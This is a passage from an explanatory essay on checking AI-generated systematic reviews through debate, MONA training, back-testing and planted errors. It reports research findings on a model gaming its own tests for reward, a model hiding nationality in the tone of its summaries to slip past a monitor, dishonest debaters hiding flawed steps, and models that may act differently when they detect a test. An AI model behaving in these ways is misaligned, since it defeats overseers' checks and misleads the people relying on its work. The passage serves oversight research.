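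Using models from different companies may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. A model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no direct relationship between them. More accurate models tended to have more correlated errors, even after accounting for shared developers.

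These models are old, and the 60% can't go into the formula above because it describes cases where both models are wrong, not how often that happens. A related result is more relevant to supervision. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake.

All this arithmetic concerns whether the steps are right. The chance that the conclusion is true also depends on how often correct steps lead to a true one:

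P(true) = P(steps right) × P(true if steps right) + P(steps wrong) × P(true if steps wrong)

If every step of a Lean proof is correct and its axioms are true, its conclusion must be true. A systematic review can reach a false conclusion even when every step is done correctly, and inspecting the steps cannot show how likely that is.

### Arguments with no visible flaw

Checking also gets harder when someone designs an argument to hide its errors. AI safety researchers encountered this problem while studying debate, in which two AI systems defend different answers to a question and a person picks the winner. The debaters break the argument into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that the person can judge without understanding the rest.

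Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested the idea with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They report in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error, so the honest one can only reply that each step has a small chance of being flawed.

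RSA-2048 is a huge number that is known not to be prime, although nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to show that it is prime picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. Their physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, the debater picks a claim that would be true if the answer were right and would have about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest person would say. The debater then defends that claim the same way, and continues until the argument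 contains enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile, so a judge can't simply reject every argument of this type. Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding the error. The other 95% of the time, the judge sees 50 correct steps, just as they would with an honest argument.

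A systematic review can have the same weakness without any dishonesty. If an AI system screens 5,000 records and its only mistake is excluding the trial that would have changed the result, a supervisor who checks 100 random decisions has a 2% chance of catching it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a false one. The argument must be either short enough to check thoroughly or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions don't have such arguments. Long experience often gives experts good reason to be 90% confident in something, but they can't write down a chain of steps that an outsider could verify. If a supervisor accepts only written steps, the expert may have to invent an argument that isn't the real reason for the belief.

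### What debate researchers did next

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to defeat an obfuscated argument without asking the honest side to find the flaw. One AI breaks its argument into claims, and a second estimates the probability that each is true. The first AI then has to pick an estimate that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither AI knows where the flaw is, the first can't reliably do this, so the obfuscated argument fails.

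Some correct arguments fail too. An honest AI can win only with an argument whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't tell true fragile arguments from false ones. A flawed step can also easily escape notice, as one did in their own work. An earlier version had an error in the main theorem, which three of the co-authors later found and fixed.

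*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between robust and fragile arguments with an example close to a literature review. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. An AI reports that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers meet both conditions, so at least a quarter of the 66 must fail. Checking one of the 66 at random gives about a one in four chance of finding a paper that fails, and checking 11 gives about a 96% chance.

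If the AI instead reports that only 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single bad paper would make the conclusion false. Checking 11 of the 50 would find it only 22% of the time, so the checker would have to read all 50 to be sure. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, the second AI can object that an argument is too sensitive, and the first AI then loses.

Their method also works when each claim rests on further claims. Suppose every claim depends on 99 others and the argument has three levels, which makes 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the chance of picking a bad claim is one in four at each level, a single debate catches the error one time in 64, and about 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability, which is far fewer than 970,299 checks. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers.

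A supervisor can use this by asking how many decisions would have to be wrong before the conclusion changed, and spending more time on reviews where the answer is one. The iron review would be one of these. But counting papers makes sense only if they can be wrong independently and a checker can recognise a bad one. If all 66 papers share a bias that no single paper reveals, the checker will approve every one.

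### Rewarding foresight

Since inspecting steps has these limits, supervisors will want to use outcomes where they can. But if developers train on outcomes carelessly, they can make the steps less trustworthy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to limit this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit for a step according to all the rewards that come after it. It can therefore learn to take an early step that makes later rewards easier to earn, even if no supervisor understands the plan. Under MONA, a step earns only two things:

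reward = immediate reward + approval

The approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be. This approach is close to what Ought had in mind for its business adviser, but adds a specific rule about which rewards may influence which steps.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote test cases for a coding problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass. It scored well in training but badly on tests the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the rewards were the same, but the model had no incentive to make its later task easier. It scored lower in training and better on the kept-back tests.

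An AI reviewer could learn the same trick if it wrote the plan for a review and later earned a reward for reaching a clear conclusion. Under ordinary training, it might learn to write defensible-looking eligibility criteria that tend to produce significant results, such as a one-year limit on follow-up. Under MONA, it would earn approval for criteria that seemed sensible beforehand, regardless of what the trials then showed.

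Another experiment shows that a monitor can read everything a model writes and still miss how it makes decisions. The model had to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decide on each one using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and based its decisions on the tone. The monitor found almost nothing wrong. The researchers revealed the model's reliance on nationality by changing only the nationality on each application, which made its decisions much less accurate. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality.

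The benefit disappeared when the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used the copy's success as the approval for the first step. The model went back to hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. So for MONA to work, overseers have to approve a step based on whether it seems good to them, without using its outcome.

With MONA, an overseer may reject a good step because they don't see its value. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move that baffled top players and later proved brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. MONA also doesn't stop a system from cheating within a single step, for instance by flattering the person who approves that step. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Their experiments used small, artificial tasks, two of which had only two steps, while a systematic review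 has many more.

### Testing a protocol on settled questions

Developers who keep outcomes out of training can still use them to check whether the approved steps work. For example, they can back-test a protocol by applying it to questions that people have since settled.

Suppose researchers choose 40 treatments that have each been tested in a large trial. For each treatment, they give an AI system only the studies available before the trial and have it carry out a systematic review. They compare the review's conclusion with the trial's. To avoid bias, they choose the questions and decide what counts as agreement before seeing any results.

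If 28 of the 40 conclusions agreed with the trials, the agreement rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 82%. That rate would be a direct but rough measure of how often the protocol leads to the right answer, which inspection can't supply. The candidate-gene protocol would have done very badly in a back-test against genome-wide studies, however good the reviews looked.

If 24 of the 40 large trials found no benefit, though, someone who answered "no benefit" every time without reading anything would agree with 60% of them. That is well within the interval around the 70%, so the protocol might be adding very little.

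But the large trials may be wrong too. Suppose each trial has an 85% chance of being right, every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the trials' errors are independent of the reviews'. Even a protocol that was always right would then agree with the trials only 85% of the time. If the reviews are right with probability q, the expected agreement is 0.85q + 0.15(1 − q). Setting this equal to 70% gives a q of about 79%, so the reviews would be right more often than the 70% agreement suggests.

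The result of a back-test also depends on how agreement is defined. LeLorier and colleagues in effect ran a back-test when they compared meta-analyses with later trials, and they found more agreement on the direction of an effect than on its statistical significance.

Researchers can learn more from a back-test if they record the certainty stated in each review. Suppose that 14 of 15 conclusions with high certainty agreed with the trials, but only 14 of 25 with low certainty did. The total is still 28 of 40, but a doctor would know which conclusions deserve more trust. With so few questions, the estimates are imprecise: the interval for the 14 of 15 runs from 70% to 99%.

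Comparing two protocols takes many more questions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a protocol that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 70%, researchers would need nearly 300 questions for each. They would need fewer if both protocols answered the same questions, but the number of large medical trials is limited.

### Did the model already know the answer?

A back-test assumes that the system doesn't know how things turned out. But a human reviewer may remember a famous trial, and a language model may have read thousands of pages about it during training. Even if researchers remove a large statin trial from the search results, a model that has read about it could be stricter with the small favourable trials that came before, and its record would still show careful, sensible appraisals.

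This could account for much of a good score. Suppose the model remembers the results of 15 of the 40 trials and gets all 15 right, but gets only 13 of the other 25. Its total is 28 of 40, as before, but its accuracy on the trials it doesn't remember is 52%.

Researchers could ask the model for each trial's result without giving it any studies, and exclude the questions it answers correctly. This would also exclude some lucky guesses, and the model might still be influenced by something it doesn't report when asked. They could disguise the drug names, but a model may recognise a trial from its size and design. A safer method is to use only trials published after the model's training data ends. The safest is to have the system review questions that trials are still testing, lodge its conclusions with someone else, and wait for the results.

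The drawback of waiting is that a large trial may take years, and developers will have replaced the model several times by then. The protocol would probably outlast the model, but a result for one doesn't automatically apply to the other.

The protocol can also leak answers. If researchers back-test today's rules on the ivermectin trials of early 2021, the rules will do well because they include checks that people added after learning what had gone wrong. A fair test would use the rules in place at the time, or apply today's rules to questions that played no part in changing them.

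### Planted answers and independent teams

Supervisors who can't wait for outcomes can test a checker with planted errors. Suppose they insert 20 errors into the numbers that an AI system has extracted and ask the checker to look for errors. If the checker finds 18 of the planted errors and 45 real ones, it seems to catch about 90%, which suggests that there were about 50 real errors and that about five remain. This method underestimates the remaining errors if the planted ones are easier to spot than the real ones.

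They could also lead an AI reviewer toward a false conclusion by giving it 25 invented study reports that share a small upward bias, like those in the earlier gene calculation. A reviewer that followed every rule would usually get the answer wrong, and they could find this out without waiting for a large trial.

But people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. A model may also detect that the drug doesn't exist, treat the case as a likely test, and work more carefully, so cases with planted errors should look like ordinary work.

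A second team can expose problems that nobody thought to plant, as long as its own work doesn't have the same problems. A different model reading the same small trials would probably not have corrected the 21 meta-analyses of statins. Supervisors would learn more from a team that used a different kind of evidence, as geneticists learned more when they turned to genome-wide studies.

### What if there are no outcomes?

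Ought could object that it recommended process supervision for questions that have no outcomes yet, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years. If researchers have the outcomes to back-test a protocol, they could train on those outcomes instead.

But testing a protocol takes far less data than training a system. Forty settled questions are too few to train a capable system, but enough to show that a protocol is no better than guessing. Researchers can also test the method for answering the thirty-year question without knowing that question's outcome.

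It is harder to know whether success on settled questions carries over to open ones, because settled questions are not a random sample. Researchers can run a large trial when a condition is common, the treatment works within a few years, and someone will pay for it. Open questions often have none of these features, and the evidence on them may come from small or indirect studies. A protocol could be right 80% of the time on heart drugs and still be useless for predicting the long-term effects of a school reform.

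Researchers can partly test this by treating some settled questions as if they were open. They could develop a protocol on questions that took less than two years to settle, then test it on questions that took ten. If its conclusions matched the settled answers to 80% of the quick questions but 60% of the slow ones, the 80% figure would not be a sound basis for trusting a thirty-year forecast. If accuracy held up across different delays, subjects and kinds of evidence, people would have some reason to rely on the protocol for questions that take even longer to settle, though less reason the longer they take.

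A protocol that worked in the past can also stop working because people start to rely on it. In Chang and colleagues' forecasting tournament, people who were rewarded partly for habits previously associated with accuracy made worse forecasts than people judged on accuracy itself. A protocol that passes a back-test should therefore be back-tested again after developers begin training systems to follow it.

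Some long-range conclusions also have parts that people can test sooner. A thirty-year forecast about a vaccine might depend on how fast immunity fades in the first two years, how many people accept a booster, and how the virus changes. Researchers can score the system's predictions of the first two fairly soon. But the engineers of the James Webb telescope also understood how its modules would work together, whereas for a policy or a vaccine, how the parts combine may be the most uncertain step.
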